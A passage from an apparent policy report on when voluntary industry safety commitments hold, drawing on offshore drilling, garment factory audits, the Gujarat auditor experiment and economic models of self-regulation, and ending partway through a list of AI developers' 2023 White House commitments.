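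The Interior Department, which oversaw MMS, often adopted those standards as regulations, so a weak standard could become a weak law. When the Macondo well blew out, no meaningful federal rule covered cementing a well or testing the cement, and no rule covered the negative-pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. Whether voluntary standards make good law depends on who writes them, and a trade body that needs its members' agreement tends to write down what most of them already do.

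The commission still wanted self-policing as a supplement to government oversight. It concluded that the industry would not reduce the risk enough without effective oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough either, partly because few people understand the technology and the government cannot match what companies pay them. It gave two examples of what happens when self-policing takes the place of a regulator. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program, which the agency's chairman ended four years later as "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had headed off federal rules on coal ash with a voluntary plan, and in 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

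The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill proposed an oil industry safety institute modeled partly on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and insisted that it operate apart from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but placed it inside API.

Some companies had managed safety well without being required to. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon built a strict management system, and it reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. Shell used safety cases in American waters, where no law required them. But both companies had learned from their own accidents, and their care could not protect the Gulf from a less careful operator. The law gave such an operator too little reason to improve, because it capped the damages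 a company would have to pay. The Oil Spill Commission said in its recommendations that drillers would probably give the risk more weight without that cap.

### The mandatory rule and its effect

The government replaced MMS with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE). In October 2010 the new agency issued a final rule (BOEMRE, 2010) that went further than the 2009 proposal by making all of Recommended Practice 75 compulsory. Operators had a year to comply. The rule requires them to analyze hazards, keep written procedures, maintain critical equipment, investigate incidents and have the system audited at least every three years. An amendment in 2013 gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work and required audits to be led by accredited outside firms, which the operator still chooses and pays.

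BOEMRE expected the rule to reduce accidents, injuries and spills, but its effect is hard to measure. As with INPO, there is no outside group for comparison, and blowouts on the scale of Macondo are so rare that going without one doesn't prove much. The government also temporarily banned deepwater drilling and imposed new requirements for well design in the same year. The main argument for the rule is therefore that the earlier approach failed. In a law review article on the regulator's role, Weaver quotes the Interior Department's acting inspector general, who said the accident had challenged 40 years of belief that existing oversight was enough.

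### Factories that had passed their audits

From the 1990s, clothing brands adopted codes of conduct for their suppliers and hired outside firms to check working conditions rather than take factory owners' word. The trade calls these checks social audits. Two disasters within eight months showed that passing an audit could be little assurance of safety.

On 11 September 2012, a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 people. The labor rights group Clean Clothes Campaign summarizes the official findings in its *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. The building had no fire alarms. Bars covered the windows, the two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and an illegally built wooden mezzanine burned so fast that it blocked the stairs. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a well-known standard for decent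 and safe workplaces.

No one at the top of the certification system had seen the factory. Social Accountability International owns the standard, and a related body accredits the firms that issue certificates. Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012) confirms that one of these firms, RINA of Italy, certified Ali Enterprises on 20 August. RINA had subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, an unaccredited company that, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, was known for approving an unusual number of Pakistani factories. Survivors later said that managers had threatened to dismiss workers who did not lie to the auditors.

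RINA maintained that the factory met the standard when it was audited and that conditions changed in the two months before the fire. Even if true, this is a poor defence of certification, because it means a factory could become deadly within weeks without the certifier noticing. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* reports that in 2020 a Karachi court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Even if arson started the fire, it would not explain why so many people could not get out.

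The main buyer was KiK, a German discount chain that took about 90 percent of the factory's output. KiK states in *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) that it had an independent firm audit the factory four times, until no fire safety problems were left, and that it placed its orders in "good faith". There is no need to doubt this, but the audits KiK paid for wrongly indicated that the factory was safe.

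Hired inspectors failed to identify that Rana Plaza, an eight-story building in Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, was unsafe. It collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. According to a complaint summarized by OECD Watch, TÜV Rheinland's Indian subsidiary had audited one of the factories in June 2012 and described the quality of the construction as good. Human Rights Watch (2018) reports that the complaint also accused the auditors of missing child labor. The Canadian retailer Loblaw had hired another firm, Bureau Veritas, to inspect its supplier there in 2011 and 2012. According to a summary of *Das v George Weston*, the lawsuit that victims brought in Ontario, Loblaw chose a "basic social audit" both times, which did not cover the soundness of the building. *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (Agarwal, Beaulne and Schiff, 2017),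 a paper from the law firm that defended Bureau Veritas, also calls the audits limited.

So Bureau Veritas may have done exactly what Loblaw ordered. The victims argued that Loblaw had taken on responsibility for their safety by writing safety standards into its supplier contracts, but the Ontario courts dismissed the case. In 2018, the German government office that handles complaints about multinational companies recommended that auditors, brands, factories and unions discuss whether factory owners should keep paying for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018).

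### The Accord and the Alliance

Within three months of the collapse, clothing companies had set up two rival safety schemes in Bangladesh. More than 200 companies, many of them European, eventually signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a contract with trade unions. Fewer than 30, mostly North American and led by Walmart and Gap, formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies ran themselves. Both were meant to last five years.

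| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspected | Engineers working for the Accord's own chief inspector | Outside engineering firms that the Alliance approved |
| Who paid for repairs | Factory owners, but brands had to make sure they could afford it | Factory owners, with loans from some members |
| Penalty for a factory that refused | Loss of orders from every signatory | Loss of orders from every member |
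| Penalty for a brand that broke its word | Binding arbitration, which a court could enforce | Expulsion, but unions had no right to arbitration |
| Share of defects fixed by the end of 2018, by each scheme's own count | About 90 percent | 93 percent |

The last row is the best evidence against the view that enforceability made the difference. The Alliance got factories to repair at least as large a share of their defects without giving unions any power over its members. It probably succeeded because, like the other scheme, it threatened factories with losing all their buyers in the group at once. A single brand that drops an unsafe supplier hurts mainly itself, since the supplier can sell to someone else.

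But the comparison has flaws. Each scheme reported its own results, and the Accord covered more than twice as many factories. The schemes also influenced each other. Many factories supplied companies in both groups, the two schemes used a common technical standard, and the Alliance had good reason to keep up with a competitor that unions and campaigners were praising, so no one can tell how the Alliance would have done on its own.

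Enforceability mattered more when the brand itself failed to deliver. In 2016 unions took two brands to arbitration under the Accord for failing to ensure that their suppliers fixed hazards on time and could afford the work. Both brands settled, and one paid $2.3 million. KiK's behavior after the Karachi fire shows what can happen without an arbitration clause. In December 2012 the company signed a memorandum with a Pakistani labor institute, under which it paid $1 million in emergency relief and agreed to negotiate long-term compensation. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, KiK argued at a meeting in July 2014 that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the company had already done its moral duty. KiK agreed to pay about $5 million more in 2016, after four victims had sued it in Germany.

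The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord's signatories renewed their agreement and extended it to Pakistan in 2023. The evidence from Bangladesh suggests that a joint threat from buyers can get buildings repaired whether or not anyone can sue the buyers, but that a binding contract gives outsiders some remedy when a buyer's commitment weakens.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

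Factory disasters reveal bad audits only after the event, and they cannot show what a better system would have achieved. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send the results to the state's pollution control board.

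The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. A plant that disliked a result could hire another auditor the next year, so a lenient auditor could expect more business.

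The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover honest work and a small profit.
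- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to accuracy.

They measured accuracy by comparing each auditor's readings with the engineers':

error = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) ÷ the normal spread of readings for that pollutant

They averaged the errors across water pollutants and across air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor who matched the engineers exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

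To check how honest auditors were under the old system, Duflo and colleagues also had engineers repeat readings at plants still under it, without telling the auditors. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59 percent were. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

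The four changes cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, from roughly 29 in every 100 readings to 5, but did not end the cheating. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of their particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent for the engineers.

Pollution also fell modestly. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the board kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

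Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution when the research team assigned and paid it than when the plant did, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the result. Higher pay cannot explain it either, because honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the usual price. Most of these auditors could do the job properly, and they did so once they no longer lost clients for it.

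### What outside inspection needs

Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed, although they found some sign that the accuracy bonus helped. They argued that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat readings, a well-paid auditor can take the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants continue to choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats some of the readings. If the fee doesn't cover sampling, an assigned auditor has a reason to skip it. A company or government that adopts only one of these reforms cannot expect the same results.

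In two of the schemes that worked best, the sites did not choose their inspectors. Nuclear plants do not pick their INPO inspectors, and the utilities split the cost by the number of reactors each owns. The Accord's signatories paid for its inspections through a common fund, and the factories had no say in who inspected them. In offshore drilling and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, companies still hire their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest that could also affect the auditors AI companies agreed to hire in 2026.

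An independent inspector also has to be asked to check the right hazards. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant, so a false report was easy to define. Bureau Veritas's audit at Rana Plaza did not cover the building's structure, so more independence would not have helped the firm find structural faults. The people who commission an audit usually decide its scope, and they can overlook the largest hazard without meaning to hide it, as BP's managers did when they tracked injury rates.

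The repeat reading is the hardest part of the Gujarat system to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney ten days later and measure the smoke again, but nobody can measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of a blowout. An inspector who is too optimistic about a rare disaster will usually seem to have been right. A second inspector can still check whether the company did the work on which its claim of safety depends. That would have meant trying the doors in Karachi and, at Macondo, reading Halliburton's laboratory results, which showed before the blowout that the cement was failing.

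## Why some promises hold and others do not: the models and what they predict

INPO's members ran their plants better after they joined, while the early members of Responsible Care cut pollution no faster than other companies. To explain the difference, economists look at what a firm loses by breaking a promise, and sociologists look at what its staff come to regard as normal. Neither explanation assumes that utilities employ more sincere people than chemical companies do. The models are simple, and some fail badly for rare disasters, but they predict when a firm is likely to keep a promise.

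### What the threat of a law is worth

Firms often promise to act because they expect a law if they don't. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modeled this for pollution. A regulator offers a firm a voluntary agreement, and both know that the legislature may impose a cut in pollution if they fail to agree. The firm signs if

cost of the voluntary cut ≤ chance of a law × cost of the cut the law would require

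In an invented example, cutting pollution by a given number of units costs the firm the square of that number, so each further unit costs more than the last. The law would require a cut of 10 units, at a cost of 100. If the law has a 25 percent chance of passing, the firm's expected cost is 25, so it will agree to cut at most 5 units. If the chance is 4 percent, it will agree to at most 2.

The threat of a law can therefore be useful even when the law is unlikely to pass. A 25 percent chance of a required 10-unit cut amounts to 2.5 units on average, but a voluntary agreement could deliver 5 units. Large cuts are disproportionately expensive, so the firm will agree to a smaller cut to avoid the risk of a large one.

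The firm will agree to a larger cut if cutting voluntarily is cheaper, for instance because it can choose its own methods. If every voluntary cut costs half as much as the same cut under a law, the firm will accept a cut of about 7 units when the law has a 25 percent chance of passing, and the full 10 when it has a 50 percent chance. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that a high enough chance of a law can lead to the ideal cut, but doesn't guarantee it.

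These figures are the most the firm would accept, and it will try to agree to less. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate*, place the outcome between the firm's limit and the regulator's. At the original costs, if each unit of pollution avoided is worth 20 to the public, the ideal cut is 10 units after counting the firm's costs. A regulator who sees only a 25 percent chance of a law would then accept as little as 1.3 units rather than risk getting no law. The agreed cut will fall between 1.3 units and the firm's limit of 5, and it will be closer to 5 if the regulator is a tough negotiator.

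Firms can also weaken the threat of legislation before any bargaining starts. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, getting a law passed takes effort, and a regulator makes less effort if the firm has already cleaned up a little, because a law would then achieve less. A modest early improvement can therefore get the firm an easier agreement later. Such self-regulation leaves the public worse off if the regulator goes on to negotiate, but better off if legislation is the only option. If the regulator can affect only how strict the law is, and not whether it passes, early self-regulation makes no difference to the public. In 1991 the oil industry asked its regulator to wait for an industry standard, which fits the case where the public ends up worse off, although the industry may have had other motives.

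Most voluntary agreements are not legally binding, so the main penalty for breaking one is facing, some years later, the law it was meant to prevent. Glachant (2004) models this choice in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. Suppose a firm has promised the 5-unit cut, which costs 25, and breaking the promise will lead to a law that costs it 40, including lobbying. If the firm gives future losses half the weight of present ones, it counts the law as a cost of 20 and breaks the promise. If it gives them nine-tenths of the weight, it counts 36 and keeps the promise. An impatient firm may sign just to delay the law, with no intention of complying. A sincere firm wouldn't do that, but its managers face the same calculation whenever budgets tighten.

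A likelier law does not always mean more voluntary action. In Lyon and Maxwell's *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), an industry acts first, and a campaign group then decides whether a law is worth fighting for. A voluntary cut helps the industry only if it is big enough to keep the group from campaigning. Keep the same costs and the same mandated cut of 10, and suppose that a campaign costs the group as much as one unit of pollution matters to it:

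| Chance that a campaign produces a law | Cut needed to prevent the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 2 | 4 | 12.5 | Cuts 2 |
| 50% | 8 | 64 | 50 | Nothing |
| 90% | 8.9 | 79 | 90 | Cuts 8.9 |

The middle row contradicts the simpler model because the parties here cannot bargain. The industry has to satisfy a group that doesn't care about the industry's costs, and when the odds of legislation are even, it would rather risk legislation than meet the group's demands.

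The evidence still favors the idea that threats matter. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a study of American policy, found that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments had little effect.

All these models assume that firms can estimate the chance that a law will pass, but politics can change after a firm signs. If the chance in the first example drops from 25 to 4 percent, the firm is paying 25 to avoid an expected loss of 4, and would keep its promise only out of good faith. The models also assume that the regulator can see how much the firm has done. If the promise is to prevent a rare disaster, a firm can satisfy the regulator with visible measures that achieve little.

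### Losses that exceed what a firm owns

The threat of lawsuits works in a similar way, but it has a ceiling. In Shavell's model of accidents, a firm decides how much to spend on care by minimizing

cost of care + chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

Suppose a hypothetical firm worth $10 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is $100 million. If victims managed to sue only half the time, its expected liability would fall to $50 million. Either way, the firm would lose money on many safeguards the public would want.

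Compulsory insurance narrows this gap a little. An insurer that covered the firm for $20 billion would have to charge at least $200 million a year, twice the firm's expected liability, and could offer discounts for safeguards. But $200 million is only 2 percent of the expected harm.

Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a firm, the threat of lawsuits gives its owners no further reason to guard against even larger ones. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, all or most of which insurers could feasibly cover. The richest technology companies could pay that themselves, but damages of $1 trillion would bankrupt most firms many times over.

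Regulation has a different flaw in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Combining regulation with liability usually works best, because the regulator can set a somewhat lower standard and rely on lawsuits to make the more dangerous firms exceed it. But if firms' assets are small enough relative to the harm, as is nearly the case for industrial-scale risks, no firm does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing.

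In his 1984 article, Shavell also weighs the cost of running each system and concludes that society should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

The basic model assumes that each firm knows how dangerous it is and cares only about money. The first assumption was wrong at BP, whose managers were watching the wrong figures. Shavell finds that a firm that underestimates its risk takes even less care. The second assumption is unfair to many managers, who would be horrified to cause a disaster whether or not they had to pay for it. But a manager who buys an unprofitable safeguard out of conscience has to explain the loss to the owners, possibly every year.

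### Who joins a scheme, and who stays out

When outsiders can't tell firms apart, a better reputation for the industry benefits every firm in it, including those that did nothing to earn it. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, notes that some communities prevent such free riding by punishing it. In some New England lobster grounds, fishermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfishes. Companies cannot do the equivalent because they may not wreck a competitor's property, antitrust law stops them from boycotting it or raising its prices, and a member that dislikes a penalty can leave.

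A scheme can still survive some free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint target or face a tax, and found that some firms still have reason to take part. Suppose ten identical companies face a law that would cost each of them $13 million, and they can prevent it by spending a total of $60 million on cleaning up.

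- If six companies share the bill, each pays $10 million. One of them can quit and save its $10 million, because the other five will carry on at $12 million each, which is still cheaper than the law.
- If five companies share it, none of them can afford to quit. The remaining four would have to pay $15 million each, so they would give up, and the company that left would face the $13 million law.

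So five of the ten companies pay the whole cost of the scheme. This result is acceptable if the public cares only about the total, as it may with a common pollutant. It is not enough if one careless company can cause a catastrophe, since the companies outside the scheme have done nothing to reduce that risk. The example also assumes that the threatened law would be expensive. If it would cost each company only $5 million, no group of any size would pay to prevent it.

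Lenox identifies a second problem: a scheme may attract the worst performers, which economists call adverse selection. Membership can help a company defend itself in court, because following common practice is evidence that it was not negligent. That protection is worth most to the worst performers. Suppose membership is worth $6 million a year to a dirty company and $2 million to a clean one, while following the rules would cost them $8 million and $3 million respectively. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the rules and gains $6 million. The clean company would follow the rules if it joined, so it would lose $1 million and stays out. If the scheme expels cheats, the dirty company can no longer profit by joining. Membership is then a sign that a company follows the rules, and may become valuable enough for the clean company to join.

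Some evidence supports this. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Because the study covered only four programs, other differences between the industries could explain the pattern, and Lenox presents the link to expulsion as speculation.

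Responsible Care had sincere members too. Lenox calls large chemical companies such as Dow and DuPont "leaders" that kept supporting the program because they had the most to lose if it collapsed. But a clean company might damage its reputation by joining, and Lenox suggests some cleaner firms stayed out and improved on their own. Expelling cheats would have helped the leaders, but expulsion can't do anything about firms that never join.

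### Two firms that would both rather pause

Free riders and cheats put their own interests first. Sincere firms have a different problem, which is that each must guess what the others will do. Suppose that two AI developers both want above all to prevent a catastrophe, and that each estimates the chance of one as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | The other firm pauses | The other firm goes ahead |
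|---|---|---|
| This firm pauses | 0.5% | 4% |
| This firm goes ahead | 2% | 3% |

Each firm thinks that pausing alone is the most dangerous choice, because it believes it is the more careful of the two and doesn't want to leave the frontier to the other. Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment in 2026 ran along similar lines. If the firm's confidence that the other will pause is c, the risks in percent are:

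if it pauses: 0.5c + 4(1 − c)

if it goes ahead: 2c + 3(1 − c)

The two risks are equal when c is 0.4, so pausing is safer only if a firm is more than 40 percent sure that the other will pause. If each is only 30 percent sure, pausing seems to carry a risk of 2.95 percent and going ahead a risk of 2.7 percent. Both therefore go ahead, though neither is greedy or dishonest, and the risk is 3 percent, six times what it would have been if both had paused.

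More rivals make this harder. Suppose a firm has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the pause by going ahead. The firm must be 40 percent sure that all five will hold back, which requires about 83 percent confidence in each, since 0.83 to the fifth power is roughly 0.4.

Game theorists call this an assurance problem or a trust dilemma. Assurance would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does. Researchers disagree about which of the two describes AI, mostly in work about rival states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because it assumes that each side cares more about its capability relative to the other's than about absolute safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) tentatively concludes that the incentives favor racing only if the opponent also races. It adds that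 an opponent is less likely to race if you hold back, which would make pausing more attractive than in the table, where the other firm's choice is fixed.

Whether a promise holds depends a lot on how bad it is to lose to a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) points out that a country whose rival wins safely might still share in the benefits. A company is more vulnerable, since it can lose its customers and investors and cease to exist. But it also has an advantage over a country, because a government can order it and all its domestic competitors to stop at once.

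The most questionable number in the table is the 4 percent risk from pausing alone. If the firm put that risk at 3 percent, the same as when both go ahead, pausing would never be the more dangerous choice, and the firm would need no confidence that the other would pause too. If it put the risk at 6 percent, it would need to be 67 percent sure that the other firm would pause. The case for going ahead therefore depends on the firm's belief that it is safer than its competitor. Every competitor may believe the same about itself, and a firm that would lose money by pausing is not well placed to judge, so even a sincere firm could persuade itself to go ahead.

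Verification helps because it gives each firm better grounds for trusting its rival. Suppose that a firm is 30 percent sure that its rival has paused, and an auditor then reports that it has. If the auditor would report this 90 percent of the time when it is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false, the firm should now be 66 percent sure, well above the 40 percent it needs, so an auditor can be wrong quite often and still change the decision. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same point about states, and argues that verification may mainly serve to establish initial trust, which would then grow as each side saw the other comply.

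Other models give less reason to expect promises to hold. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), both sides gain from mutual restraint, but each is still tempted to advance in secret, and the agreement gets harder to police as computing power spreads. If a follower six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that good information can backfire near the end of a race, because a side that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system first. As a remedy, it proposes sharing the prize so that coming second is not a disaster.

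### How careful people come to accept danger

The models so far all treat a firm as a single decision-maker that weighs a risk it can see. Sociologists have studied how organizations stop seeing such a risk. The best-known account is Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

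The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all. When engineers found an eroded seal after a flight in 1981, they investigated and concluded that enough of a safety margin remained. Each time they found more damage after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted, ran further tests and judged that it was safe to fly. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from the design became the new baseline and made the next, slightly larger departure look small. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's rules and believed they were being careful.

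A run of successes makes this easier. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The accident happened on the program's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, there was a 79 percent chance that all of the first 24 flights would return safely. Those flights therefore could not show who was right, though it would have been natural to take them as support for the managers' estimate.

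Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organization works within three limits, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or has an accident. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both pressures move the work toward an accident. People notice costs and fatigue every day, but they often discover the limit of safe operation only by crossing it. Several departments may also use up the same safety margin without knowing that the others are doing so. The decisions before the Macondo blowout fit this description well.

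Critics doubt that drift fully explains what happened. The presidential commission's account of Challenger put more weight on a choice that particular people made the night before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA officials challenged them, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The commission said the managers did this to accommodate a major customer. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause a catastrophe. So not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, and calling the decision drift may excuse the people who made it.

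Researchers usually begin with a disaster and trace the relaxed rules that led to it. They seldom study organizations that relaxed similar rules and never had an accident, so nobody knows how often drift leads to disaster. Rasmussen's limit of safe operation is also hard to test, because no one can measure how close an organization is to it before an accident. The best evidence that Vaughan's finding applied beyond Challenger came in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost with another crew of seven. Investigators found that NASA had come to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank much as it had accepted damage to Challenger's seals.

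Both readings of Challenger suggest that good faith may not be enough to prevent an accident. If Vaughan is right, sincere people can talk themselves into accepting a danger one step at a time. The commission's account, if correct, shows that sincere engineers can recognize the danger and still be overruled by managers trying to please a customer. A firm can partly guard against both problems by writing down in advance what result would make it stop, and by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the schedule, although a firm that can change its own rules can also change the stopping condition.

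### Sanctions in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm doesn't respond. They pictured the options as a pyramid. Most cases end at the base, with advice and persuasion. If those fail, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal penalties, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence.

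Ayres and Braithwaite thought that firms have mixed motives. A regulator that punishes first insults the managers who wanted to comply and teaches them to do the minimum, but other firms will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Their enforcement pyramid therefore starts with persuasion and escalates to severe penalties. Starting gently lets the regulator find out which kind of firm it is dealing with, and the threat of severe penalties gives firms a reason to heed its polite requests. INPO's methods resemble the lower levels of this pyramid, with the federal regulator's power to close a plant at the top.

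The approach assumes that the regulator will meet the firm many times, can tell whether it has complied, and is willing to use the harshest penalty. Each assumption can fail. For example, a government may be unwilling to shut down a company on which its economy or army depends, and the company will know it. Escalation is also poorly suited to activities in which the first failure could be catastrophic, because the regulator may never reach the second step. These activities need a licence or another check before they start, with persuasion kept for lesser breaches.

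Short and Toffel tested part of this theory in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised to look for their own violations and report them to the government. Plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

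The second finding seems to conflict with Segerson and Miceli's model, in which threats are what make voluntary commitments work. Both could be right if threats are more effective at getting firms to sign than at changing how they operate afterward. Short and Toffel could not assign inspections or threats at random, so the plants that promised without a threat may have been more willing from the start. Even so, their results give regulators a reason not to reduce inspections when a plant makes a promise.

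Governments are tempted to reward volunteers with lighter regulation because it requires little spending. Innes and Sam (2008) describe two American programs that differed on this. Under 33/50, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement. Under the later Performance Track program, the EPA offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Such rewards may reduce free riding, as Lenox suggests, but they will also attract poor performers unless someone checks which firms deserve them.

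*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) makes the strongest theoretical case for voluntary commitments in AI. It models a race between two companies for a large prize. Working safely costs more and takes longer. A company that ignores safety moves faster, at 1.5 times the speed in most of the examples, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. Companies tend to copy the strategies that have earned others the most.

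At that speed, the results depend on the chance of a disaster:

- Below about 33 percent, two reckless companies do better on average than two careful ones, because the extra speed makes up for the risk.
- Between about 33 and 78 percent, both would do better if both were careful, but recklessness tends to spread because a lone reckless company beats a careful one to the prize.
- Above about 78 percent, recklessness is so dangerous that companies become careful without any rule.

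Only the middle range needs intervention. Punishing all unsafe work would help there, but it would also suppress risk-taking in the lowest range, where such risk-taking benefits society in the model. A regulator often can't tell which range a new technology is in.

Han and colleagues therefore let the two companies agree in advance to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other company or an outside institution penalizes it by slowing it down. A company that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment, but it gains no advantage, because a rival that would have kept the agreement also stops being careful. With these rules, most companies end up careful when the risk is in the middle range and free to take risks when it is in the lowest, and nobody has to know the true risk beforehand. This depends on effective penalties, because some companies sign and then break their word when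 punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat.

The companies in this model choose whether to sign the agreement, but it binds them once they do. The agreement is closer to the Bangladesh Accord, which brands joined freely and unions could enforce, than to a safety policy that a company can rewrite. It is unclear how one AI developer could lawfully slow down another, so the penalties would probably have to come from a contract or a public body.

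A larger problem is that the model leaves out harm to everyone else. In a disaster, the reckless company loses its winnings but outsiders are unharmed, which is how a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as acceptable. If a disaster also did outsiders ten times as much damage as the prize is worth, society would be better off with two careful companies once the chance of disaster passed about 3 percent, not 33. The freedom to refuse, which Han and colleagues count as an advantage of their scheme, would then let companies keep taking risks whose harm falls on other people.

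## 2023 to 2025: AI developers' promises and the first counts of compliance

The safety promises that AI developers made from 2023 onward carried no agreed penalty for breaking them, unlike the agreements in Han and colleagues' model. Companies first made joint promises to the White House. Anthropic and others then wrote their own safety frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one each. By the end of 2025, outsiders had begun to check which companies had kept their promises.

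### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their promises to the Biden administration on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, among them IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In a short text that the White House published, the companies promised to:

1. have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous uses, which the industry calls red-teaming;
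2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognize them;
6. publish what each model can and cannot do, with the results of safety tests;
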